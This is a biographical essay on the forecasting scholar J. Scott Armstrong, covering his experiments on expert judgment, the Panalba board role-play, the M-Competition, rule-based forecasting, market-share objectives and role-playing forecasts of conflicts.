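# J. Scott Armstrong: the life and work of a forecasting scholar, 1937 to 2023

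## From industrial engineer to critic of expert forecasts, 1937 to 1980

J. Scott Armstrong (1937–2023) was an American professor of marketing at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and one of the people who turned forecasting into an academic field. He helped found the field's professional body and two of its journals, according to *In memory of Professor J. Scott Armstrong*, a memorial notice by the International Institute of Forecasters. For some fifty years he argued that forecasters should choose methods by how well they predict in fair comparisons, not by an expert's reputation or a model's sophistication. Eric Bradlow, who chaired his department, recalled in the Wharton School's obituary, *J. Scott Armstrong*, that Armstrong's question at meetings was always what a scholar had found that was useful. He became more widely known for a bet on global temperatures that he offered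 former US vice president Al Gore in 2007. The University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *J. Scott Armstrong, Marketing* credits the bet with putting him third on a website's 2010 list of the country's most famous college professors.

Forecasting methods fall into three broad families. Suppose a company wants to know how many cameras it will sell in Sweden next year. It can ask its sales manager, and if the manager answers without following any structured procedure, the result is unaided judgment. It can carry the sales figures forward, say by adding last year's growth to last year's total. This is extrapolation, which uses only the past values of the series it predicts. Or it can build an econometric model, an equation that links sales to their presumed causes:

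sales = a + b₁ × income + b₂ × price

The company estimates the weights a, b₁ and b₂ from past data. It then needs forecasts of income and price before it can use the equation to forecast sales.

The usual benchmark for judging these methods is the no-change forecast, which predicts that the next value will equal the latest one. It requires no skill and costs nothing, so a method that is no more accurate adds nothing.

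### Education, industry and Wharton

Armstrong's résumé, Armstrong (2019), lists his birth as March 26, 1937, in Glenside, Pennsylvania, a suburb just outside Philadelphia. The Almanac and the Wharton obituary both give Philadelphia as his birthplace. His own account seems safer, since the obituaries may have named the nearby city instead of the suburb.

Armstrong earned two bachelor's degrees at Lehigh University, in applied science (1959) and industrial engineering (1960), then worked as an industrial engineer at Eastman Kodak in Rochester, New York. He stayed until September 1963, apart from a few months in the US Army. At Kodak he improved employee incentive systems, set up a quality-control program and wrote what he described as the first software forecasting program for production planning. He then earned a master's degree in industrial administration at Carnegie Mellon in 1965 and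 a doctorate in management at MIT in 1968. During his graduate studies, he developed Xerox's first computer program for inventory control in the summer of 1964 and worked in market research at Polaroid from May to September 1966. At Polaroid he developed the company's first sales forecasting program for international markets.

Wharton hired him as an assistant professor in 1968 and promoted him to associate professor four years later. According to the Almanac, he became a full professor only in 1998, which would mean he spent twenty-six years as an associate professor. Neither the Wharton obituary nor his résumé gives a date for that promotion. He retired in 2020.

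### Early research

While still a doctoral student, Armstrong (1967) criticized factor analysis in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*. Computers had recently made the technique much easier to use. It searches many correlated measurements for a few underlying variables, or factors, that could account for them. Social scientists were using it to discover, for example, the basic dimensions of national cultures without first proposing any. Armstrong tested the technique on data whose underlying factors he already knew.

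His invented analyst, Tom Swift (named after a boy inventor in American children's books), has to classify 63 metal boxes, seven in each of nine metals. Swift's staff measure eleven properties of each box, six of which, including volume and weight, can be calculated from the other five (length, width, thickness, density and cost per pound). Swift knows no geometry and follows the conventions of the day, keeping only factors that account for more variance than a single measurement would. He gets three factors that together explain 90.7 percent of the variance but are hard to interpret. One combines thickness, width, volume and weight, and he calls it "compactness". Another combines density and price, which he calls "intensity", and he names the third "shortness". When he adds further properties such as hardness and boiling point, he gets five factors, including "impressiveness" and "transference".

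A version with four factors, including separate ones for length, width and thickness, came much closer to the truth, but only someone who already knew how boxes work would have had a reason to prefer it. Armstrong concluded that researchers must write down which factors they expect, and how they should relate, before they look at the data. Preacher and MacCallum, who later reexamined the metal boxes, urged researchers to replace the routine that Swift followed, nicknamed "Little Jiffy", with more appropriate methods of factor analysis. Their criticism has merit, because the technique assumes linear relations and Armstrong, as he himself noted, had built some of his data by multiplication. But choosing a better method also requires some idea of what one expects to find, so his demand for a theory stated in advance still holds. Armstrong continued to distrust using data to pick the model, and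 in his 2019 résumé he still advised against stepwise regression, data mining and machine learning for forecasting.

Armstrong saw value in econometric models. In 1970 he published an application of them to international marketing, the subject of his summer at Polaroid, and in 1972 he and M. Grohman compared methods for long-range market forecasting. By 1978 he was arguing that econometric methods are relatively more useful for long-range forecasts than for short-range ones, which by his account contradicted the opinion of econometricians. The camera example illustrates the reasoning. Over three months Swedish incomes and camera prices hardly change, so the latest sales figure already contains most of what a forecaster can know. Over ten years both may change a great deal, so it becomes useful to know how strongly sales respond to them.

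Armstrong also worked on market research in these years. In 1977, he and T. Overton proposed a way to correct mail surveys for the people who never reply. The researcher measures how answers change from the early waves of replies to the late ones, then extends that trend to the people who didn't reply. In its faculty profile of Armstrong, the Wharton School calls the method widely used.

### The drug company's board

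Armstrong also spent five years running an experiment on business ethics that proved relevant to prediction. *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (Armstrong, 1977) started from Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which many ordinary people gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Armstrong wanted to know whether the role of manager could exert the same kind of pressure.

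The case was based on a real drug, Panalba, an antibiotic that combined several drugs in a fixed ratio. The Upjohn company sold it, and in 1969 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned to ban it. Participants read that Panalba caused an estimated 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year, and that competitors sold equally effective substitutes at about the same price without the serious side effects. They also read that the drug brought in about $18 million a year, 12 percent of Upjohn's gross income in the United States. Armstrong made up some details, including the accounting figures, to make it clear that the case was extreme.

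Each group played a board of seven directors and had 45 minutes to choose among five options. These ranged from recalling the drug at once and destroying it to continuing to sell it while using legal, political and other means to block the ban. In between, the board could stop production, stop promotion, or keep selling until the ban took effect. In the invented accounts, a recall would cost stockholders $20 million and customers nothing. Blocking the ban would cost stockholders only $4 million, but customers would bear $33.8 million in uncompensated deaths and illnesses, and the total loss would rise from $22 million to $38 million.

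Armstrong varied what he told the boards about their duty. Control groups received no statement about it. Stockholder groups read that the board had resolved to maximize profits, and saw only the stockholders' losses. Stakeholder groups read that the board had to consider everyone who contributed to the firm, and also saw the losses to customers and employees. The last groups also saw the full accounts, and their boards included representatives of employees, customers, suppliers and the local community.

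| Version of the board | Groups | Fought the ban | Chose a middle option | Recalled the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 57 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Duty to stockholders | 41 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Duty to all stakeholders | 57 | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| Stakeholder representatives on the board | 59 | 22% | 49% | 29% |

Almost 2,000 people in ten countries took part between 1972 and 1977, mostly management students, with some executives on training courses. Neither nationality nor age made a statistically significant difference. The fuller accounts, which showed the harm to customers, did not help by themselves. Control boards that saw them were, if anything, slightly more inclined to the worst decision. Decisions improved only when directors both had these figures and understood that they were responsible for the people affected.

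People's opinions of the case were a poor guide to how they acted when role-playing it. Armstrong gave a written description to 71 other students, managers and faculty members and told them that Upjohn had fought the ban. Ninety-seven percent called the decision socially irresponsible, and only 2 percent said they would have made it as chairman. Yet nearly four in five control boards chose to fight the ban, as had Upjohn itself, which obtained a court injunction against the FDA and kept selling Panalba abroad after losing the American market in March 1970. Armstrong took this as some support for using role-playing to predict decisions, an idea he later developed into a forecasting method.

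The scripts favored the outcome, which weakens the evidence. Three of the seven directors in the control version started out in favor of Panalba, and the president's script mentioned a friendly judge and a lobbyist's plan to have the FDA overruled. Those details make the 79 percent less impressive as a prediction of what Upjohn would do. But they cannot explain the drop to 23 percent, because the boards with a duty to all stakeholders used the same scripts, with only the statement of duty and the accounts added. Philip Hilts discussed the experiment in *Protecting America's Health*, his 2003 history of the FDA.

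### *Long-Range Forecasting*

Armstrong published his first major book, *Long-Range Forecasting: From Crystal Ball to Computer*, in 1978. A second edition followed in 1985, and the book sold more than 15,000 copies. It covered forecasting methods ranging from judgment to econometric models. On his résumé, Armstrong cites it for the finding that econometric methods forecast more accurately than judgment or extrapolation over long horizons.

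The book also offered a remedy for a common fault of extrapolation. A straight-line forecast adds the same growth every year without end, and few real series behave that way. Armstrong proposed shrinking the trend toward zero, a practice that forecasters now call damping and usually write as

forecast h years ahead = latest level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × yearly trend

where φ is a number between 0 and 1. If sales stand at 100 and have been growing by 10 a year, the straight line reaches 150 after five years. With φ at 0.8 the damped forecast reaches about 127, and it never passes 140 however far ahead one looks. At φ = 0 the formula gives the no-change forecast and at φ = 1 the straight line, so damping is a compromise between the two. Everette Gardner's experiments later supported the idea, as Armstrong notes. He credits the 1978 edition with a similar proposal to damp seasonal adjustments,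 which later work also confirmed.

### The seer-sucker theory

In the summer of 1980 Armstrong made his case against unaided judgment in the magazine *Technology Review*. *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980) jokingly proposed that customers will go on paying people who offer to see the future, however much evidence piles up that nobody can. His serious claim was that a little knowledge of a subject improves forecasts of change, but expertise beyond a minimum that anyone can acquire quickly adds almost nothing and may even do harm. He therefore advised hiring the cheapest expert. He limited the claim to forecasts of change and granted that experts are useful for other things, above all for assessing the current situation.

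Much of the evidence came from psychology and finance. In a study by Austin Grigg, psychologists with doctorates, trainees and undergraduates each listened to ten-minute interviews with three clients and predicted how the clients would answer personality tests. The psychologists did no better than the trainees, but both groups beat the undergraduates, as Armstrong's theory would predict. Roy Johnston and B. F. McNeal had 12 hospital staff predict how long 379 mental patients would stay. Their accuracy ranged from 63 to 86 percent, and the more experienced staff were no more accurate. The economist Alfred Cowles reviewed 255 editorials by William Hamilton, a *Wall Street Journal* editor with a reputation for predicting the stock market. Hamilton had forecast 90 changes in the market's direction between 1902 and 1929, and 45 of those forecasts were correct.

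Armstrong also reported three exceptions, studies in which experts were slightly more accurate. One was George Wise's check of 1,556 predictions published in the United States between 1890 and 1940. Armstrong considered whether journals might prefer surprising results, but thought it unlikely. Michael Mahoney had sent 75 reviewers versions of a paper that differed only in their findings, and the reviewers strongly favored the version that agreed with accepted opinion.

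Armstrong's main explanation for why people keep paying for expert forecasts was that an expert takes the blame. In one study, New York courts accepted psychiatrists' opinions about which patients were dangerous in 87 percent of cases, although research had repeatedly found that psychiatrists could not tell. He thought experts failed to learn because they looked for evidence that agreed with them. He drew on an experiment by P. C. Wason in which people had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 by proposing other triplets. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Most people guessed something narrower, such as adding two each time, and tested only triplets that fitted their guess. Only about a quarter got the answer. When the others learned that their rule was wrong and tried again, about half still looked for evidence to confirm it. Armstrong therefore advised forecasters to weigh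 several hypotheses against each other, and clients to consult at least three independent experts, preferably six to ten.

The weakest part of the case is the generalization from these fields to all forecasting. Stock prices already reflect much of what analysts know, so their failure to beat the market is little evidence about expertise in a field such as engineering. Armstrong conceded that the conditions under which his theory holds were not well known.

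Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, ran a much larger test. He spent some twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Armstrong cited them as support. The results on accuracy closely fit Armstrong's curve, in which accuracy rises with expertise at low levels and then flattens. Specialists did hardly better in their own field than experts from other fields did. Both groups beat undergraduates who had read a short briefing, but the experts did not clearly outperform simple extrapolation in any area.

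But Tetlock also found a difference between experts that the seer-sucker theory does not predict. Those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily were more accurate than those who fitted everything to one big theory. He and Barbara Mellers followed this up in the Good Judgment Project, part of a tournament that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of world events, and after each season the organizers placed the best 2 percent, whom they called superforecasters, in teams of their own. If the superforecasters had merely been lucky, their scores should have fallen back toward the average the next year, but they kept their lead.

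So seers do exist in a modest sense, at least for questions that resolve within about a year, as most of the tournament's did. This counts against the broad form of Armstrong's theory, but less against his advice, because the organizers identified the superforecasters by scoring their forecasts, and few superforecasters were professionals in the subjects they forecast. Armstrong had written in 1980 that experts should have to prove that their expertise was useful in a given area, and a scored record of past forecasts is one way to do that.

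## Founding a field and testing its methods, 1980 to 1996

Armstrong needed collaborators and data to score forecasts on a large scale, and a journal that would publish the results. He found all three through Spyros Makridakis, a Greek management scholar at INSEAD, a business school in France. Makridakis and a colleague, Steven Wheelwright, had begun teaching forecasting there because no other professor wanted the course. Existing books each covered one family of methods, so in 1973 the two men published a general one, which sold more than 120,000 copies.

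Spyros Makridakis told Fildes and Nikolopoulos (2006) in an interview that the book's success and the interest he met at companies persuaded him to try to create a new academic field. He recruited Armstrong, Robert Fildes and Robert Carbone, none of whom he knew well, and said he chose them partly on instinct.

Makridakis wanted to unify forecasting and make it useful to business. Fildes, a British statistician by training, recalled the subject in *Superforecasters of Tomorrow* as an orphan among operations research, statistics and econometrics. Armstrong wanted a discipline in which evidence would settle arguments, and in *Reflections on Forecasting in the 1980's* (1989) he named empirical verification as forecasting's most appealing quality. Carbone shared Armstrong's interest in accuracy, and in 1982 the two published a survey in which both academics and practitioners named accuracy as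 their main criterion for judging forecasts.

The International Institute of Forecasters took several years to found, so accounts give different dates. The institute counts Armstrong among its founders from 1979 onward, while Armstrong dated the venture to 1980. The group held the first International Symposium on Forecasting in Quebec City in 1981, according to the institute's *44th International Symposium on Forecasting*, and Fildes dates the institute to that year. The institute now gives 1982, as does Armstrong's résumé. The *Journal of Forecasting* began publication that year, and Armstrong became the institute's first president. But he had been a director since 1981, so the institute seems to have existed in some form before its official founding.

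The symposium grew quickly. Armstrong chaired the 1983 meeting in Philadelphia, which drew 1,100 people, and the 1987 meeting in Boston, which drew 800. By 2004 Fildes thought 350 was a realistic attendance and blamed the decline on the field's fragmentation. Makridakis blamed it on a shortage of new ideas.

Wiley published the *Journal of Forecasting*, but the founders fell out with the company and in 1985 started the *International Journal of Forecasting* with another publisher. Makridakis later called forcing the break "a big mistake" and said they should have been more political. Fildes replied that having two journals had benefited the field, even if it came about by accident. Makridakis was not convinced and pointed to the *Strategic Management Journal*, which he thought had become better established because it was the only journal in its field.

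### Armstrong as editor

Makridakis was the first editor-in-chief of the new journal, according to his curriculum vitae, the University of Nicosia's *Makridakis Spyros* (2025). Armstrong was an editor of both journals and left the second at the end of 1989. In his farewell editorial, he wrote that his policy had been to require authors to disclose their data and methods in full before the journal would accept a paper. He also wanted them to compare several reasonable hypotheses, as the geologist T. C. Chamberlin had recommended in 1890. Armstrong contrasted this with advocacy, in which researchers present only the evidence for their own method.

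His most unusual procedure, the "Note to Referees", let an author who expected a hostile reception ask the referees to judge a study's design without seeing its results. Referees who don't know the findings cannot favor the ones they agree with, which was the bias Michael Mahoney's experiment had found. Some journals have since adopted a stricter version, called a registered report, in which referees approve the design before anyone collects the data.

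Few authors used the procedure, which disappointed Armstrong. He noted that only one author had complained of bias against controversial findings, and that this author had refused to use the procedure. Having only one complaint is weak evidence of fairness, since most authors send a rejected paper elsewhere.

His research on journals gave him further reasons for the policy. He reported a bias against publishing and citing controversial findings, and concluded that peer review slows scientific progress. He also reported that invited papers contained more important findings, were cited more often and cost less to process than papers that went through ordinary review. This comparison is hard to interpret, because editors presumably invite people whose work they already think well of.

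Armstrong also found that less intelligible writing raised a scholar's prestige and the chance that a journal would accept a paper. As an editor, he tried not to reward such writing. He gave his copy editor, Martha Lightwood, much of the credit for the journal's good readability scores. He also claimed, without offering a comparison to support it, that his guidelines for attracting and evaluating papers explained why the journal's citation rate in 1988 almost matched that of *Management Science*, a leading journal in the field.

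### The M-Competition

The test that did most to establish the field's habits appeared in the first volume of the *Journal of Forecasting*. Makridakis traced it to a consulting visit in the 1970s. At the time, academics regarded Box–Jenkins as the most accurate extrapolation method. For each series, it selects an equation from a large family that relates the current value to earlier values and earlier errors. The executive he visited used a simpler method because he couldn't explain Box–Jenkins to his boss. Makridakis decided to measure how much accuracy the company was giving up.

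He and his assistant Michèle Hibon collected 111 real series and found, to their surprise, that accuracy did not improve as the methods became more complicated. Simple exponential smoothing did as well as Box–Jenkins or better. It forecasts with a running average that gives more weight to recent data:

new forecast = α × latest value + (1 − α) × previous forecast

If α is 0.3, the previous forecast was 100 and the actual value was 110, the next forecast is 103. The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* rejected the paper. The Royal Statistical Society published it in 1979, but when Makridakis presented it there, prominent statisticians told him that he got such results because he was not a good statistician.

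So for the M-Competition he asked specialists to apply the methods themselves. The organizers gave them 1,001 economic, business and demographic series but held back the most recent values to score the forecasts. For annual series, the specialists had to forecast six years. The methods ranged from moving averages and several kinds of exponential smoothing to Bayesian forecasting and Box–Jenkins.

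Makridakis and eight coauthors, including Carbone and Fildes, published the results in 1982. The results confirmed the earlier study. Sophisticated methods were generally no more accurate than simple ones. Combining forecasts by averaging the predictions of several methods was generally more accurate than using a single method. According to Makridakis, Allan Andersen, who produced the Box–Jenkins forecasts, admitted that his method was no better than simple exponential smoothing.

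Armstrong, who was not one of the authors, organized an open commentary on the competition with E. J. Lusk, and the same journal published it in 1983. Some commentators wanted forecasters to integrate judgment with statistical methods. Critics also objected that the competitors had not known what the series described or what was affecting them. Makridakis answered with a second competition, in which participants could question the companies that supplied the data, and a third with more series and more methods. Both gave much the same result as the first, although machine learning methods won later contests.

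In their interview, Fildes raised a problem with using competitions to choose a method. Forecasters had criticized statisticians for assuming that the model that best fits the past will best predict the future, but choosing the method that won the last competition also assumes that what worked before will work again. Makridakis replied that a simple method stays close to the basic pattern in the data, whereas a complicated one often picks up patterns that don't last. That explains why simple methods often win, but not which method suits a particular series.

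### Rule-based forecasting

Armstrong worked on that question with Fred Collopy, an information systems scholar at Case Western Reserve University. *Rule-Based Forecasting* (Collopy and Armstrong, 1992) described if-then rules for weighting several extrapolations according to the features of a time series and what the forecaster knows about its causes.

Collopy and Armstrong began by asking 49 practitioners and academics what affects the accuracy of extrapolation, and found little agreement. Thirty-two percent agreed that simpler models do better on highly random series, 24 percent disagreed, and the rest had no opinion. Collopy then interviewed five experts, including Armstrong, Fildes and Makridakis, and recorded them thinking aloud as they forecast six series. Most of their 99 forecasting rules came from these recordings.

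To use the system, an analyst first describes the series by 18 features. A computer calculates eight of them, such as the direction of the trend. The analyst judges six from a graph, including whether the last value looks unusual, and supplies four from knowledge of the subject. The most important of these is the direction in which known causes push the series, which Collopy and Armstrong called its causal forces. Sales of a product, for example, usually have growth forces, because customers become richer and more numerous. If sales have recently fallen, the rules shrink the downward trend, since the company will probably cut prices or advertise more.

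The rules then weight four extrapolations. One is the no-change forecast. Another is a straight line fitted to the whole history, which captures the long-term trend. The other two, Holt's and Brown's methods, are versions of exponential smoothing that estimate the recent trend. Suppose that a series has an unstable recent trend and unknown causal forces. For short-range forecasts, one rule moves 20 percentage points of weight from Holt's and Brown's methods to the no-change forecast because of the instability. Another moves 5 points to it from the straight line because the causes are unknown. With invented growth estimates, the calculation looks like this:

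| Extrapolation | Yearly growth | Starting weight | Weight after both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-change forecast | 0 | 0% | 25% |
| Straight line | 10 | 20% | 15% |
| Holt's method | 4 | 40% | 30% |
| Brown's method | 5 | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average growth | | 5.6 | 4.2 |

Because of doubt about the series, the system has reduced the predicted growth by a quarter. Other rules build a separate long-range model that relies more on the straight line, and damp that model's trend as the forecast reaches further ahead. Finally, the system blends the two models, giving the long-range one more weight for distant years.

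Collopy and Armstrong illustrated the system with General Motors, whose sales dropped in 1970, the last year of data they could see. They suspected an unusual event and later learned that a strike had cost the company 20 percent of its annual sales. The system therefore replaced the 1970 figure with the average of that figure and the forecast it would have made for 1970 a year earlier. This kept the strike from dragging down the forecasts for the next six years.

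For the main test they took 126 annual series from the M-Competition. They tuned the rules on 36 and forecast the other 90 in three batches, updating the rules between batches. The benchmark was an equally weighted average of several smoothing methods. The median percentage error of rule-based forecasting was 13 percent lower than the benchmark's for forecasts one year ahead and 42 percent lower for those six years ahead.

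The 42 percent is less impressive than it looks because the equally weighted average was a weak benchmark at six years, less accurate than the typical method it combined. Collopy and Armstrong also warned that researchers had already studied the M-Competition data intensively, and that they might have learned rules that worked only on those data.

They also measured accuracy with what they called the relative absolute error:

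relative absolute error = |error of the method| ÷ |error of the no-change forecast|

Suppose the latest value is 100, a method predicts 104, and the actual value is 110. The method misses by 6 and the no-change forecast by 10, so the ratio of their errors is 0.6. A ratio below 1 means the method did better than assuming no change. Because the units cancel out, researchers can compare errors on car sales with errors on population. The ratio also accounts for how hard a series is to forecast, because the no-change forecast misses by more when the series changes a lot.

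Collopy and Armstrong used the geometric mean to average the ratio over many series. If a method halves the error on one series and doubles it on another, the ordinary average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which makes the method look harmful. The geometric mean is 1. Because the ratio becomes enormous when the no-change forecast is almost exactly right, they capped it at 10 and set a floor of 0.01.

They used this measure to examine when the rules helped. For series whose causal forces they knew, rule-based forecasting had a median error over six years that was 45 percent below that of the no-change forecast and 23 percent below that of the equally weighted average. When they didn't know the causal forces, rule-based forecasting and the average performed about equally well. These results are less reliable than those of the main test because they include the series the researchers had used to tune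 the rules.

Everette Gardner made the most damaging comparison in 1999, when he found that a single method, exponential smoothing with a damped trend, performed about as well as Collopy and Armstrong's system of 99 rules. Armstrong had long argued for simple methods and damped trends, and he and Collopy had hoped that fewer and simpler rules would replace theirs.

*Rule-Based Forecasting*, a later summary by Armstrong, Adya and Collopy, put the reduction in error at one-third under ideal conditions, which included a strong trend, a long horizon and good knowledge of the subject. Without these conditions, the method neither helped nor harmed. But they were still comparing the method with equal weights, so the result doesn't answer Gardner's criticism. The idea of causal forces holds up better, since a forecaster can use it to adjust any extrapolation.

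### Profit and market share

Armstrong and Collopy also studied how managers set objectives. Many companies aim for market share, their portion of all sales in a market, on the theory that profits will follow. The two surveyed 102 marketing professors and students, 57 percent of whom believed that this goal would raise long-term profits. *Competitor Orientation* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1996), which Armstrong ranked as his best paper, tested whether people would give up profit to beat a rival.

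The 1,016 participants, mostly business students with work experience, played a marketing manager who had to choose a high or low price for a new product. The high price always earned their company, Big Guys, twice as much over five years. Some participants saw only these figures. Others also saw what their rival would earn, in one of two versions called "harm" and "beat".

| Five-year profit, in millions of dollars | Low price | High price |
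|---|---|---|
| Big Guys | 40 | 80 |
| Rival in the "harm" version | −100 | 40 |
| Rival in the "beat" version | 20 | 160 |

With no information about the rival, 14 percent of participants chose the low price. The share was 34 percent in the "harm" version and 60 percent in the "beat" version, where only the low price put Big Guys ahead. Information about the rival was enough to make decisions worse, although information alone had not improved them in the Panalba experiment.

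Crushing a rival might pay off after the five years, so Armstrong and Collopy extended the forecast to 20 years. Even then, 45 percent chose the low price in the "harm" version and 30 percent in the "beat" version. In another test, they asked participants to judge past results instead of a forecast. Participants chose which of two division managers to keep, knowing that both divisions had the same market value and that one manager had earned much less profit but had done better against a rival. Of 167 participants, 43 percent kept the less profitable manager.

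These variations make long-term profit an unlikely explanation for most of the choices. The size of the effect is less certain, because Armstrong and Collopy could not explain why extending the forecast halved the share choosing the low price in the "beat" version, and because participants had no money at stake. But in an earlier experiment by David Messick and Warren Thorngate, players earned real money, and almost 90 percent of their later choices were competitive once they could see each other's gains.

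A field study supplied weaker evidence. In the 1950s the economist Robert Lanzillotti had published the pricing goals of 20 large American corporations. Armstrong and a colleague rated each company's goals on a scale from only profit to only market share. Companies that favored market share earned lower returns on investment in every nine-year period from 1947 to 1982. All four that pursued only profit survived to 1994, while four of the six that pursued only market share failed.

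The returns had differed in the same way before 1947, which Armstrong and Collopy took as a sign that poor results in the 1950s had not driven companies to chase market share. They wrote that they could not think of another factor that would explain the differences, but industry is an obvious candidate. The companies seeking profit included DuPont and General Electric, while those seeking market share included a grocery chain, a meatpacker and a steelmaker. Some industries earn lower returns than others for decades, whatever their managers' goals, and the study did not compare companies within the same industry.

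Armstrong and Collopy advised managers not to use market share as an objective and not to compare business with sport or war. Ten years later, in *Competitor-oriented Objectives*, Armstrong and Green (2006) added 12 new studies that supported the conclusion. They also complained that managers had ignored the earlier evidence.

### The institute in 2026

The institute still runs the symposium and publishes the *International Journal of Forecasting*. It set its 46th symposium for June 28 to July 1, 2026, in Montreal. The program announced in the International Institute of Forecasters' *46th International Symposium On Forecasting* (2026) included machine learning, judgmental forecasting, electricity demand and supply chains. Fildes places data science and machine learning at the forefront of the discipline, but he complains that many newcomers propose algorithms without knowing that exponential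 smoothing, now some 70 years old, is still hard to beat on business data. In 2026 the journal invited papers on open-source forecasting software, which makes forecasts easier to reproduce.

The institute also publishes *Foresight*, a quarterly magazine for working forecasters. In it, Makridakis recently gave a critical review of his 2017 and 2018 forecasts about the effects of AI and made new ones about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most intellectual work. The International Institute of Forecasters (2026) announced six commentaries on the new forecasts for the magazine's 82nd issue. Fildes examined the barriers that could slow the spread of AGI and argued that the future holds more possibilities than Makridakis's two scenarios, in which AGI becomes the "greatest partner" or the "greatest peril". Mostafa Bakr considered how much automated production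 economies can absorb. Azul Garza and Renée Rosillo asked forecasters to examine whose data their models include. Davis Wu argued that society should use the AI agents it already has instead of waiting for AGI, and proposed using them under human supervision to plan for changes in demand.

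## Principles, role-playing and election forecasts, 1997 to 2023

Armstrong next tried to turn the results of the field's tests into advice that working forecasters could follow. In 1997 he opened a website, ForecastingPrinciples.com, and in 2001 he published *Principles of Forecasting*, a handbook with chapters by 40 authors. They reviewed the research on each method and condensed it into principles, or rules for what to do under given conditions. Armstrong and Green, in *Forecasting Methods and Principles*, count 139 principles and 123 expert reviewers.

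One principle, called decomposition, is to break a very uncertain quantity into parts, estimate each part and multiply the results. In 1975 Armstrong and two colleagues asked people questions such as how many packs of Polaroid color film Americans used in 1970. Some people guessed the total, while others estimated its parts. Across this experiment and two similar ones, decomposition reduced error by 42 percent on average. In *Demand Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2012) add that it helps most when the total is highly uncertain and above a million.

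Another principle is to combine forecasts, giving each the same weight unless strong evidence favors one. In Armstrong's chapter on the subject, averaging reduced error by about 12.5 percent across 30 comparisons. He also proposed that the more realistically a method represents a conflict, the more accurate its forecasts are.

Armstrong graded the evidence for each principle, and some rested only on common sense or accepted opinion. A review of 17 forecasting textbooks found that the typical one mentioned 19 percent of the principles, and a review of forecasting software found that the programs left out about half. Armstrong also turned the principles into a checklist for auditing forecasts, in which raters score how closely a forecaster's procedure follows them. He and Green later used it to audit climate forecasts.

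*Persuasive Advertising* (2010) applied the same approach to advertisements. Armstrong drew principles of persuasion from published research and built a 195-item checklist for rating how well an advertisement follows them. Raters he and his colleagues hired online largely agreed with each other. Armstrong reported that the resulting index predicted an advertisement's effectiveness more accurately than copy testing, in which researchers measure how a sample of consumers responds to it. He found no evidence-based persuasion principles in a sample of advertising textbooks and handbooks.

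### Role-playing real conflicts

Kesten Green, then at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, tested Armstrong's idea about realism in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) by comparing three ways of predicting what the parties to a real conflict would decide. In role-playing, which he and Armstrong later called simulated interaction, volunteers took the parts of the people involved and negotiated until they reached a decision, which was used as the forecast. Game theorists tried to deduce the decision from each party's incentives, and the remaining participants used unaided judgment. Everyone chose from the same list of possible decisions.

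Four of the six conflicts Green used, including Panalba, came from Armstrong's earlier research. He added a nurses' pay strike and an investment decision at British Steel, which he took from a television documentary and disguised as "Zenith Investment". He also changed the names in one version of the nurses' case. One game theorist recognized another of the conflicts, so Green discarded the theorist's forecast for it.

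Most of the role-players were university students. In the nurses' dispute, each group of five had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. The others had to accept the mediator if they did not settle within 30 minutes. To find game theorists, Green e-mailed 558 addresses, most from the lists of two professional organizations, and 21 people sent him forecasts.

Across the six conflicts, role-players chose the actual decision an average of 64 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for game theorists and 28 percent for people using unaided judgment. Random guessing would have been right 27 percent of the time. The game theorists' lead over unaided judgment came from Panalba, in which all the role-players belonged to one company and nobody represented its customers. Without that case, game theorists were right 28 percent of the time and people using unaided judgment 27 percent.

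Critics suggested that other kinds of conflict might suit game theorists better. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had themselves tried to predict. He changed the names and other details in all three. The game theorists did better on these, at 39 percent, but the role-players were right 63 percent of the time. The combined results, without Panalba, were as follows:

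| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgment (students) | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government over financial support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players and team owners over revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| An appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| A takeover bid for a telephone company | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
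| British Steel's investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| A university employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| The nurses' strike | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Green and Armstrong had asked 77 academics, students, managers and others to guess how accurate each method would be. The median guess was 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for simulated interaction, so the result was unexpected. Game theorists with less than five years' experience were right 38 percent of the time, and those with more experience did worse, at 29 percent.

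Eight conflicts are a small sample, and the game theorists were unpaid volunteers who mostly spent less than 40 minutes on a forecast, though those who took longer did no better. Armstrong, who had an interest in the method, supplied 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts in the 2002 study. But role-players averaged 66 percent in the five conflicts that Green prepared himself, compared with 55 percent in Armstrong's three. A writer who knows how a conflict ended may also hint at the outcome in the description. That might help role-players more than other forecasters, although everyone read the same account.

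A simpler approach is to imagine the other side's point of view. Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense during much of the Vietnam War, said he would have made better decisions if he had done this. Green and Armstrong tested this advice in 2011 and found that it did not make forecasts more accurate. They thought the interactions between several parties were too complicated for one person to work through.

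### Structured analogies

Role-playing requires a group of volunteers for every forecast. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) proposed a method that needs only a few experts. Each expert lists similar past conflicts, rates how closely they resemble the current one and matches their outcomes to the possible decisions. An administrator then derives the forecast, usually from the outcome of each expert's closest analogy. Having an administrator do this makes it harder for experts to pick whichever precedent supports their opinion.

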